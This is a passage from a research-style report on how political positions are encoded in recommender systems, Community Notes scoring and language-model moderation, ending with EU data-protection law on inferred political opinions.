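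In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier, delete the direction it uses, and repeat with a new classifier on what is left until none does better than guessing. They tested the method on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, using words with male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent.

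Each round also removes a dimension that may contain other useful information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that the embeddings shrink with every projection and would eventually reach zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing only the direction between the two groups' averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and disturbed the remaining similarities between words less. In the tweets, removing the direction between the party averages gives both parties the same average, so a linear probe has no difference to use.

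Items can also stay grouped after the direction that separated them is removed. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings from which other researchers had deleted a single gender direction. A clustering algorithm split the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations into two groups, which still matched the original associations for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the deletion. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

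This matters for recommenders because they also work by similarity. Suppose a platform has four equally large groups, two left-wing at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and two right-wing at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each group has an outlet at its own position. Left and right both average (0, 0), so no direction correlates with politics. But for a user at (1, 0), the recommender scores their own group's outlet 1, both right-wing outlets 0 and the other left-wing outlet −1. The feed still starts with a left-wing outlet, even though linear erasure would find nothing to remove. *Shielded Representations* proposes finding what to delete with neural networks instead of linear classifiers, and these could detect patterns like this.

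### Two removal experiments

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied repeated projection to their reconstruction of X's account recommender, stopping when the best remaining direction correlated with left-right position no more than chance would explain. Faverjon and colleagues instead shrank the two political dimensions of the recommender they had trained on shared links. Both teams then computed new recommendations, without showing them to users, and found opposite effects on political diversity.

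| | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Faverjon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended items | Accounts to follow | Websites to link to |
| Change to the embedding | Repeated projection | Two of twelve dimensions shrunk to zero in steps |
| Recommendations per user | 50 | 10 |
| Cost | 20.6% less information about X's actual suggestions | Accuracy lower by 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Political diversity | Rose | Fell |

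Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured diversity by the standard deviation of the suggested accounts' left-right positions. After the change, average diversity rose by a Cohen's d of 0.477, or about half the typical spread between users. If the values follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen list from after the change would be more diverse than one from before it about 63 percent of the time.

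Some of this increase may have come from worse recommendations, because randomly chosen accounts would be more politically mixed than accounts chosen to suit the user. Deleting the same number of random directions would show how much. As a partial check, the researchers removed other attributes in the same way, and none of these removals changed the list of suggested accounts as much as removing left-right position did.

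The suggested accounts posted about nearly the same topics as before, with a similarity of 0.948 between the old and new suggestions, where 1 means identical. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti take this as evidence that the suggestions stayed relevant. But they sorted posts into only 19 broad topics, so a left-wing and a right-wing commentator who both post about the news would look alike, and users might not want to follow the new accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also argue that a recommender based on inner products can no longer use political position once the linear information about it is gone, but the example of the four groups shows that this is not guaranteed.

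Faverjon and colleagues multiplied every user's and every website's values on the two political dimensions by 1 − α, and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Since this shrinks both sides of the inner product, an α of 0.5 leaves a quarter of the two dimensions' contribution to the score. When α reached 1, accuracy fell by 0.02 for users on the right and by 0.11 for those on the far left. A drop of 0.11 means about one fewer correct website in each list of ten, when the average list had only three or four correct, though the researchers describe the loss as marginal.

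As α rose and every group's recommendations moved towards the political centre, the lists became less diverse. The lists had initially mixed mainstream outlets with partisan ones from the user's own side, and the mainstream outlets gradually replaced the partisan ones. A far-left user therefore saw less left-wing material, but did not see a balance of left and right.

### How one deletion can raise or lower diversity

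The earlier table of four users and five outlets shows how this happens. Without the second factor, only popularity remains. Every user's score is then 1 for M and 0.5 for each other outlet, so M ranks first for everyone.

Real countries have more than one mainstream outlet. If the table had three outlets like M, and the recommender showed each user three outlets, all four users would now see only those three. If left-wing outlets score −1, mainstream ones 0 and right-wing ones 1, each user's list would have a standard deviation of zero. User A would have lost L1 and L2 without gaining R1 or R2.

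If the table has no outlet like M, deleting the factor has the opposite effect. With two recommendations each, A sees L1 and L2 before the deletion, a list with no political diversity. After the deletion, all four outlets tie at 0.5. If the recommender breaks the tie at random, A gets one outlet from each side two-thirds of the time.

French news sharing resembles the first case because people of all political leanings link to the big mainstream outlets. Account suggestions may be closer to the second. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti excluded accounts a user already followed, which probably removed many mainstream ones, and a list of 50 has more room for variety than a list of 10.

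The studies also measure diversity differently. Faverjon and colleagues gave each website the average position of the users who linked to it. A newspaper that everyone links to therefore counts as centrist, even if left-wing and right-wing users link to different articles. A list of ten such newspapers has almost no measured diversity. Accounts in the X study have positions of their own, but only 31 percent of them had an estimated position.

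The two methods also remove different amounts of information. Repeated projection continues until no significant linear trace of left-right position remains, while shrinking two dimensions leaves any political information in the other ten. Applying both methods to both recommenders would help show whether the method or the type of item explains the opposite results.

Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Political Coordinates*, give another reason why removing political information may not diversify a news feed. Some topics get most of their coverage from one side, so a recommender that matches only topics could still recommend one-sided articles. They propose using political information to find articles read by people with different biases on the same topic. In a simulation with 40,000 articles from 41 American news outlets, this produced more politically varied recommendations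 than standard methods.

The simulation did not account for users becoming annoyed by what they read. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that evidence on politically diverse recommendations is mixed, and that seeing more of the other side may sometimes increase hostility towards it. A more diverse feed is therefore not necessarily better for users.

### Political skews on TikTok and X

Experiments and audits on real platforms measure what people see, and some also measure effects on their opinions. They test whole algorithms, not the latent political direction, so a political skew could come from that direction, the supply of posts, predictions of engagement or a rule written by an engineer.

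*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 tests using automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then spent six days watching what TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more from the opposing side, much of it attacks on Democrats. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations.

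If users and videos were spread evenly around zero, a political direction alone would give the two kinds of account mirror-image feeds. The imbalance suggests something else also contributed, such as a larger supply of anti-Democratic videos. Likes, comments and other visible engagement figures did not explain the imbalance, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism from their data.

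In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of attitudes to policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

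Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers explain this by the fact that people who switched it on began following conservative activists. After the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts they found through it. Deleting a political direction might likewise change little for existing users, since they would still follow accounts they found while it was in place.

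Participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Only 24 percent had started on the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Such differences could explain some of the gap between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but not the effect of switching it on, because the researchers assigned that switch at random.

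A browser extension recorded what some participants would see in each feed. A post in the algorithmic feed was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be conservative than one in the chronological feed, and 1.0 point more likely to be liberal. The algorithm also showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists.

Averaging over all users can make personalisation look like a bias towards one side. If 60 users are on the right and 40 are on the left, and each sees ten extra posts from their own side, right-wing posts gain 600 views and left-wing posts gain 400. *Auditing the audits* (2024) shows this on a simulated platform modelled on Twitter. Averaged over all users, the platform's ranking could seem to favour the mainstream right, but when the researchers grouped users by their politics, it favoured each user's own side.

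Gauthier and colleagues' results are more convincing because the study also separated users by party. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3 percent of political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4 percent in the chronological one. If the algorithm had simply shown Democrats more posts from their own side, that share would have fallen, so the increase is evidence of a conservative lean. However, the algorithm boosted activists' posts more when they came from the user's own side, as a recommender using a political direction would.

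### Language models that rerank feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model directly affected how posts were ranked. The experiment ran on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and the model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Control groups kept their original feeds.

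After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first group), so the true effects could be very small. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. Reducing the posts also made people less angry and sad while using the feed, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

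The experiment changed how much hostile content people saw, which is different from changing the left-right balance of their feeds. This may be why it affected feelings towards the other party, although Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect from X's algorithm. The reranking cut exposure to flagged posts by 91 percent, while switching between X's two feeds changed many things at once.

The result also shows that ranking posts with a language model can have a measurable political effect. The researchers intended this effect and chose what the model should detect, but a model that scored one party's posts more harshly could also introduce a lean. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but that doesn't show that the model flagged both parties' posts equally often. The findings don't apply directly to X's current ranking system, which adapts a language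 model's architecture to predict engagement rather than using a language model to evaluate posts.

### The baseline for comparison

Whether an algorithm seems to make feeds more partisan depends partly on what it is compared with. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with chronological order. Readers placed the tweets favoured by the algorithm 0.24 standard deviations further from the political centre, and those tweets were also more hostile to the other side, by the same amount. An inner product's tendency to favour extreme items could contribute to the first result, but an algorithm could also produce it just by learning that strong opinions attract replies.

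*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared YouTube's recommendations with what people chose to watch. Each group of automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the others chose only from YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the one that kept following the person's history, especially when that person watched a lot of far-right content. A recommender can therefore respond to a user's politics and still offer a more moderate selection than the user would choose.

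Even deliberately slanted recommendations may not change opinions quickly. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports three experiments with YouTube videos about gun policy and the minimum wage, in which recommendations slanted towards one side had limited effects compared with balanced ones. The experiments cannot rule out slower effects, or the kind of effect Gauthier and colleagues observed on X, which works through the accounts people choose to follow.

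*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found the pattern closest to what a political direction would produce. It compared how Twitter treated different accounts that volunteers already followed. For 51 far-left volunteers, the algorithm amplified tweets from far-left accounts by 21.8 percent. The amplification declined with political distance and became a reduction of 11.2 percent for right-leaning accounts, although that reduction is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For more moderate left-wing volunteers, accounts further to the left seemed to lose reach, whereas the political part of the inner product alone would predict a gain. That estimate is also uncertain, but it fits a ranking in which politics is only one of many influences.

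## Political structure in content moderation

A recommender with a political direction tends to show people more of what their own side likes, but Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, uses such a direction to find notes that appeal to both sides. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note to all users only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A program works out who usually disagrees by giving every rater and note a position, using only the ratings and no party labels.

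Language models that moderate posts may also contain a political direction, but nobody intends it to affect their decisions.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The formula comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, and is matrix factorisation with three extra terms:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Here r̂ᵤₙ is the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u*, where Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The baseline μ is the same for everyone, and iᵤ measures how lenient the rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

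Community Notes gives each note a single score for all users, the note's intercept, with a main cut-off of 0.40. The score discounts fᵤ·fₙ, the term an ordinary recommender would use to rank notes for each user, because that term represents approval due to a shared viewpoint.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), left-wing raters are at −1 and right-wing raters are at +1. Ten people rate each of two notes, and eight of them find it helpful.

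| | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Average rating | fₙ | iₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 Helpful | 0 of 2 Helpful | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | Hidden |
| Note B | 4 of 5 Helpful | 4 of 5 Helpful | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | Public |

For note A, the formula has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right. An intercept of 0.2 and a position of −0.5 give these values, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. For note B, the formula has to predict 0.8 for both sides, so the position is 0 and the intercept is 0.5.

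If only one side has rated a note, many combinations of intercept and position fit equally well. The program chooses between them by minimising

Σ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + λᵢ(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + λ_f(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

As in ridge regression, the terms with λ penalise large numbers. Wojcik and colleagues set λᵢ to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03, so an intercept is penalised five times as heavily as a position of the same size. Suppose eight left-wing raters all find a note helpful and nobody on the right rates it. With the other numbers fixed as above, the smallest penalty for getting from the baseline of 0.3 to a rating of 1 comes from a position of about −0.58 and an intercept of only 0.12, so the note stays hidden even though every rater found it helpful.

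### The middle of the axis

The zero point of the axis is arbitrary, as in an ordinary recommender, but here it affects which notes become public. If we move every rater one unit to the right, the left-wing raters are at 0 and the right-wing raters at 2. Note A's intercept must then be 0.7 to give the same predictions, since 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0 for the right. Note A would now score higher than note B, although no rating has changed. Gamba and colleagues argue that no other way of processing the ratings can avoid this ambiguity, because it is a property of the ratings themselves.

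In practice, the penalties determine the zero point. The penalty on the raters' positions is smallest when the average rater is at zero. If that were the only influence and four-fifths of the raters were left-wing, the left would be at −0.4 and the right at 1.6. Note A's intercept would then be 0.5, and X would publish it even though only the left supports it. The other penalties also affect the zero point, so the real effect could be smaller. But the middle that the program finds depends more on the people who rate notes than on the electorate.

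Community Notes contributors are not a representative sample. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) counts 1,408,000 users who had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, report that the most active 1 percent of raters supply 23.1 percent of ratings. In simulations, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, found that biased raters strongly affected which notes the algorithm published, and that small coordinated groups could exploit this.

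### From the Birdwatch pilot to the current system

Twitter started the system in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Its first rule required 84 percent of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared that rule with the new algorithm in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw a note chosen by the new algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans rated the new algorithm's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the old rule's notes, while the difference among Democrats was about three points.

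In a second survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, the algorithm's notes reduced agreement with the tweets' main claims by 26 percent. In an experiment on the platform itself, users who saw notes on posts were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet them. However, the surveys covered only 38 and 46 notes, and when the researchers asked whether a tweet was accurate instead of whether people agreed with its main claim, the notes had no significant effect. Wojcik and colleagues suggest that some people accept a correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

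*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares ratings before and after the new algorithm began in March 2022. The positions of contributors and notes became less divided, while contributors' leniency and the notes' helpfulness stayed the same. The algorithm may have encouraged people to write and rate less politically. But the pool of contributors also grew, and the penalties keep the positions of people with few ratings close to zero. Andreou and Sirivianos found two distinct camps among raters with at least 50 ratings, but not among all raters. Many newcomers could therefore make the crowd look less divided even if nobody changed their behaviour.

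X's main scoring program still uses the cut-off of 0.40 and the intercept penalty of 0.15, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). X has added other scoring programs for particular topics and groups of users, including the Gaussian scorer, which has a cut-off of 0.62. Each program represents a viewpoint as a single number. A note must also meet other conditions, including being within 0.5 of zero on the axis.

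One of the original filters removes raters whose judgement often differs from the eventual result. In the 2022 version, at least 66 percent of a rater's early ratings had to match the provisional outcomes. Together with a filter on people's records as authors, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. The agreement filter protects the system from careless or malicious raters, but could also exclude people who honestly disagree with the consensus.

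X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can examine the system in a way they cannot examine most recommenders, but they can reproduce it only approximately. *Needs More Ratings* reports that a rebuild of the main program with X's settings approved only 59.7 percent of the notes that the original had published.

AI programs can now also write Community Notes on X. According to X's documentation, developers use an interface that lets their programs search for eligible posts and propose notes. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reported that the bots "must earn the ability to write notes" and can lose it.

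*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI writer that first predicts whether a post will receive a public note and skips posts that seem unlikely to. It uses the post author's followers, posting history and past record with notes to make these predictions. This saves effort, but the writer learns from outcomes that the bridging rule has already shaped. If notes on a politician's posts rarely become public, the writer may learn to stop proposing them.

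### Bridging on other platforms

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes Community Notes' approach as an example of bridging-based ranking, which promotes items that people approve of across a division. It aims to increase understanding between the sides without requiring them to agree. Engagement-based ranking, by contrast, promotes posts that people are likely to click, share or reply to, and so can reward outrage. Polis, a consultation tool that Taiwan has used for digital policy, works similarly to bridging-based ranking. It groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and shows how much support each comment has in every group.

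Meta has introduced its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Meta, *Community Notes*). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that Meta's rating system is based on X's published algorithm, and that YouTube and TikTok have adopted similar systems. Meta had previously paid professional fact-checking organisations, many of which lost that role when the new system arrived, Columbia Journalism Review reported in *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*.

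X has also tested the idea on ordinary posts. In a pilot reported by Social Media Today, Community Notes contributors with a range of viewpoints rated posts that had received early likes. X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach during the test, but might later help it highlight posts "liked by people who normally disagree". A feed built this way would favour posts near the middle of the political axis over the posts on the reader's own side that feeds usually favour.

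### Notes that never become public

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed the 1.88 million notes written by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, 11.97 percent became public, raters rejected 2.81 percent, and the other 85.22 percent remained undecided. In the set that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, 10.85 percent of notes were public by June 2026.

Political notes do especially badly. Around each of four elections, notes about the election were less likely to become public than notes in general.

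| Election | Election notes made public | All notes made public |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39 percent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation became public. Of the posts for which people had proposed notes, 3 percent of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1 percent of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account had public notes.

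Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this a consequence of the design. They are right that a rule requiring agreement will rarely publish notes that divide people, however accurate the notes are. But we cannot tell from the figures how many of the hidden notes deserved to be public, because some political notes are misleading or express an opinion. Truong and colleagues ran simulations in which they could define in advance which notes were helpful, and found that the algorithm hid a substantial fraction of the helpful ones. Whether the fraction is similar on X depends on how closely the simulated raters match real ones.

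Lowering the cut-off would publish more notes but reduce quality somewhat. *Needs More Ratings* tested a cut-off of 0.32, which added about 23,100 notes with an average grade of 0.851. The paper's own precedent-based method added a similar number with an average grade of 0.910.

The notes that do become public seem fairly accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research in which the notes mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the system depends on professional fact-checking in different languages, also describes them as tending to be accurate, at least in some domains. In *The trust consensus paradox*, the research institute ISD found that people across the political spectrum appeared to trust the notes.

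Delay is a greater weakness. In early 2025, for notes that became public, the median delay was 4 hours and 47 minutes from submission and 15 hours and 17 minutes from the original post. Many people will have seen a popular post by then.

The evidence on partisan balance is harder to interpret. In the United States, 12.9 percent of posts with a proposed note by right-leaning users received a public note, compared with 8.3 percent of those by left-leaning users. The researchers could count only posts that were still online. Users had deleted 33.4 percent of posts with public notes and 15.1 percent of the others, so the gap could arise if left-leaning users were more likely to delete a post after it received a public note.

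Suppose right-leaning users deleted 33 percent of their posts with public notes, and both groups deleted 15 percent of the rest. By a rough calculation, left-leaning users would have had to delete about 59 percent of their posts with public notes for the true rates to be equal. That difference in behaviour is large but possible. The right-leaning posts could also have been misleading more often, or the raters could have favoured notes against them. A comparison of outcomes cannot separate these explanations.

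### When the main division is not left against right

The program places notes along whatever axis best predicts the ratings. To find out what this axis represented, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared it with political positions they estimated from which members of parliament people followed. In the United States, the axis closely matched left and right. About 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95 percent of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

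Across 13 countries, a user's position on the main division in the follower network predicted which side the notes on their posts would fall on. The average AUC was 0.808, with a low of 0.729 in Israel and a high of 0.850 in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the axis also partly followed attitudes to elites and institutions. The same code can therefore adapt to different countries without anyone choosing the division.

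This flexibility changes what counts as agreement. A note that both left-wing and right-wing supporters of the establishment like will count as bridging a divide if the axis in their country separates left from right, but as one-sided if it separates people who trust institutions from people who don't.

One axis may be too few. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings with two numbers for each rater and note, one per axis. To test how many axes were useful, they took a smaller set of later data and measured the typical error on ratings they had left out. The error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, and 0.290 with two. A third axis made almost no further difference.

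Notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine were furthest from the centre on the second axis, so Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, though they had no direct measure of trust. To check whether the second axis merely reflected the topic, they learned raters' positions on two axes from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. For both topics, positions on the second axis improved the predictions more than positions on the first. But this second axis correlated only weakly with the one learned from the full data (0.26), so the two may not measure the same thing.

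Among notes that hardly divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, 71.5 percent of those nearest the centre of the second axis were public, compared with 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. This difference does not establish that the use of a single axis kept the other notes hidden, or that adding a second would make them public.

Suppose equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users rate a note, and half of each side trusts institutions. Those who trust institutions find the note helpful, and the rest do not. Its average rating is 0.5, so with a baseline of 0.3, its intercept in a one-axis model is 0.2. Adding a second axis explains why the raters disagree but leaves the intercept at 0.2. In the real data, Andreou and Sirivianos found that such notes had low intercepts with either one axis or two.

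X would have to change the rule as well as the model. It could require agreement across both divisions, which would hide even more notes, or accept agreement across either one, which would publish the note in the example. The second option would also publish notes supported by people on both sides of the political divide who distrust institutions, including some notes that contradict good evidence.

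For small languages, the shortage of raters matters more than the number of axes. In Greek script, 7.76 percent of notes were public, compared with 10.85 percent of all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for how many ratings the notes received, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 percent.

### Language models as moderators

Community Notes uses its political axis openly, but a language model that checks posts for hate speech or false claims could use one without anyone noticing. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving older language models extra training on left-wing or right-wing text, then training them to detect hate speech and misinformation. Models with different leans made different mistakes. The left-leaning models were better at recognising hate speech against groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning models were better at recognising it against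 groups such as white people and men. When detecting misinformation, each side's models tended to be stricter with news sources from the other side.

The experiment is strong evidence that a political lean can carry over into moderation, because the models learned from different text but judged the same posts. It is weaker evidence about the size of the problem today. The models were small classifiers, and the researchers had deliberately given them a political lean. A platform that uses a current language model would more likely give it a written policy to apply to each post.

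Newer experiments suggest that this kind of judgement can also shift. When Zhang steered language models, their labels for policy statements changed, but not in the same direction for every model, so researchers can't assume that a left-leaning model will be stricter with the right. In the later thesis, Zhang lists content moderation among the uses of language models that make such distortions a concern. The statements covered subjects that moderators often face, including abortion, transgender people's access to bathrooms and aid to Gaza. But the models were asked to label each statement's politics, not to decide whether it broke a rule.

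A political persona is a more ordinary way to change a model's viewpoint, because it takes only a sentence in the prompt. A platform might use one deliberately, for example to imitate a politically mixed panel of moderators. In the experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues, political roles changed probe readings for controversial actions but not for ordinary moral questions. If moderation decisions followed the same pattern, a persona would change them little for obvious threats and slurs but a lot for borderline posts. This prediction still needs a direct test, because the experiment measured activations, not decisions.

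Such a change could leave overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose 1,000 posts include 100 borderline ones that break no rule, 50 from each party's supporters. A neutral moderator wrongly removes 10 from each side. The same moderator with a partisan persona wrongly removes 18 from the other side and 2 from its own. Both make 20 mistakes and have the same accuracy, but the second wrongly removes nine times as many posts from the other side as from its own.

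### Separating bias from differences in the posts

A moderator can remove more posts about one group than another without being biased, if more of the posts about that group are hateful. Suppose there are 1,000 posts about each of two groups, with 200 hateful posts about the first group and 100 about the second. A classifier catches 90 percent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, whichever group they concern. It will flag 220 posts about the first group (180 hateful and 40 harmless) and 135 about the second (90 hateful and 45 harmless).

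An auditor should compare error rates for each group, counting missed hate speech and wrongly flagged posts separately. These rates can differ for reasons other than bias. If hate speech against one group mostly uses well-known slurs and hate speech against another relies on hints and jokes, any classifier will miss more of the indirect kind.

Comparing two models helps to separate a political lean from differences in the posts. Suppose one model misses 10 percent of hate speech against Black people and 30 percent of hate speech against men. The model could have a political lean, or the posts about men could be subtler. If a second model, identical except for the political text in its training, misses 25 percent and 15 percent of the same posts, respectively, the posts cannot explain the difference between the models. Feng and colleagues used this design, which shows that political training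 affects the errors but does not show which model has the right balance.

An auditor can test a single model already in use by changing one detail of a post and keeping everything else the same. AlDahoul and Zaki did this by varying only the poster's job. A political version could attribute the same false statistic to a Democratic and a Republican senator, or to a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper. Any consistent difference in the model's output would be due to the attribution. Swapping the target of an insult is less reliable, because the same words can be a slur against one group and meaningless against another.

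The auditor also needs correct labels to measure errors against, but the people who label posts have political views of their own. If most of them lean left, a left-leaning classifier will appear more accurate than it is. One remedy is to recruit labellers from across the political spectrum and report error rates separately for each side's labels. The Community Notes formula could estimate which posts labellers of all political leanings call hateful, though it would have the same difficulty finding the true middle.

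These tests don't identify what inside the model causes the difference. An auditor with access to the model's activations could delete the political direction, repeat the swapped-source test and see whether the gap shrinks. For comparison, the auditor could also delete random directions and directions for related attributes such as race. If the gap shrank only when the political direction was deleted, and the model still recognised clear cases as well as before, that would be good evidence that the model had been using politics in its decisions.

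## Whether an inferred political position is protected data

A recommender with a political direction contains an estimate of each user's politics, even if nobody at the company has looked for it. In the European Union, that estimate may be unlawful. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits companies from processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list similar rules in Brazil, South Korea and Switzerland.

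Storing data counts as processing. Article 9 can therefore apply to a position that a recommender encodes but never uses.

### What "revealing" covers

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law (C-184/20). Heads of publicly funded institutions had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The CJEU held that publishing such data is processing of sensitive data, because information can be revealed indirectly, through "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

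The ruling's formal answer mentions only sexual orientation, although the Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions. Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" sexual orientation. The judges accepted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link, but they still applied the broad reading to sexual orientation, which makes political opinions the easier case. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy also interprets the ruling as covering political views.

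A 2023 case, C-252/21, is closer to the situation of a recommender. Facebook collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, and linked the data to their accounts. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if such processing allows sensitive information to be revealed, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted it. A platform therefore can't defend itself by showing that it never meant to capture its users' politics. However, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether Facebook's data "actually allow such information to be revealed".

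The words "actually allow" leave open how accurate an inference has to be. Suppose users' true positions and the model's positions both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*. The chance that both put a user in the same half of the political spectrum is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If inferred and actual political positions are jointly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.887, as in the reconstruction of X's recommender, places 85 percent of people on the correct side of the median. A correlation of 0.62, as in the early version of the French experiment on shared links, places 71 percent correctly, and a correlation of 0.3 places 60 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The CJEU gave no figure for how accurate an inference must be, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say that regulators would have to define a threshold.

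### Consent and public data

A platform could ask for explicit consent. The ruling's operative part, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, allows even a dominant social network to rely on consent, but the company has to prove that users gave it freely.

Another exception, which the CJEU interpreted narrowly, covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Visiting a website does not make data public in this sense. Clicking Like or Share does so only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand to make that information accessible to an unlimited number of people. Links that someone deliberately posts for anyone to see might qualify, but clicks and viewing time would not.

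The exception for data that users have made public may not cover an inferred political position, even if every input is public. A user who has publicly shared 2,000 links has not published the left-right position that a recommender calculates from them. The CJEU requires exceptions to be read strictly, so relying on this one would be risky for a platform.

### Rules on advertising and feeds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing people ads based on profiling with the sensitive data defined in Article 9 of the GDPR, even if they consent. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests or behaviour.

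A separate regulation on political advertising, fully in force since October 2025, bans profiling with sensitive data to target political ads online. Other targeting of these ads that uses personal data requires the person's explicit consent to the use of that data for political advertising. Both rules cover how data is used for targeting, so a platform that stored political positions but kept them out of its advertising system would not violate them.

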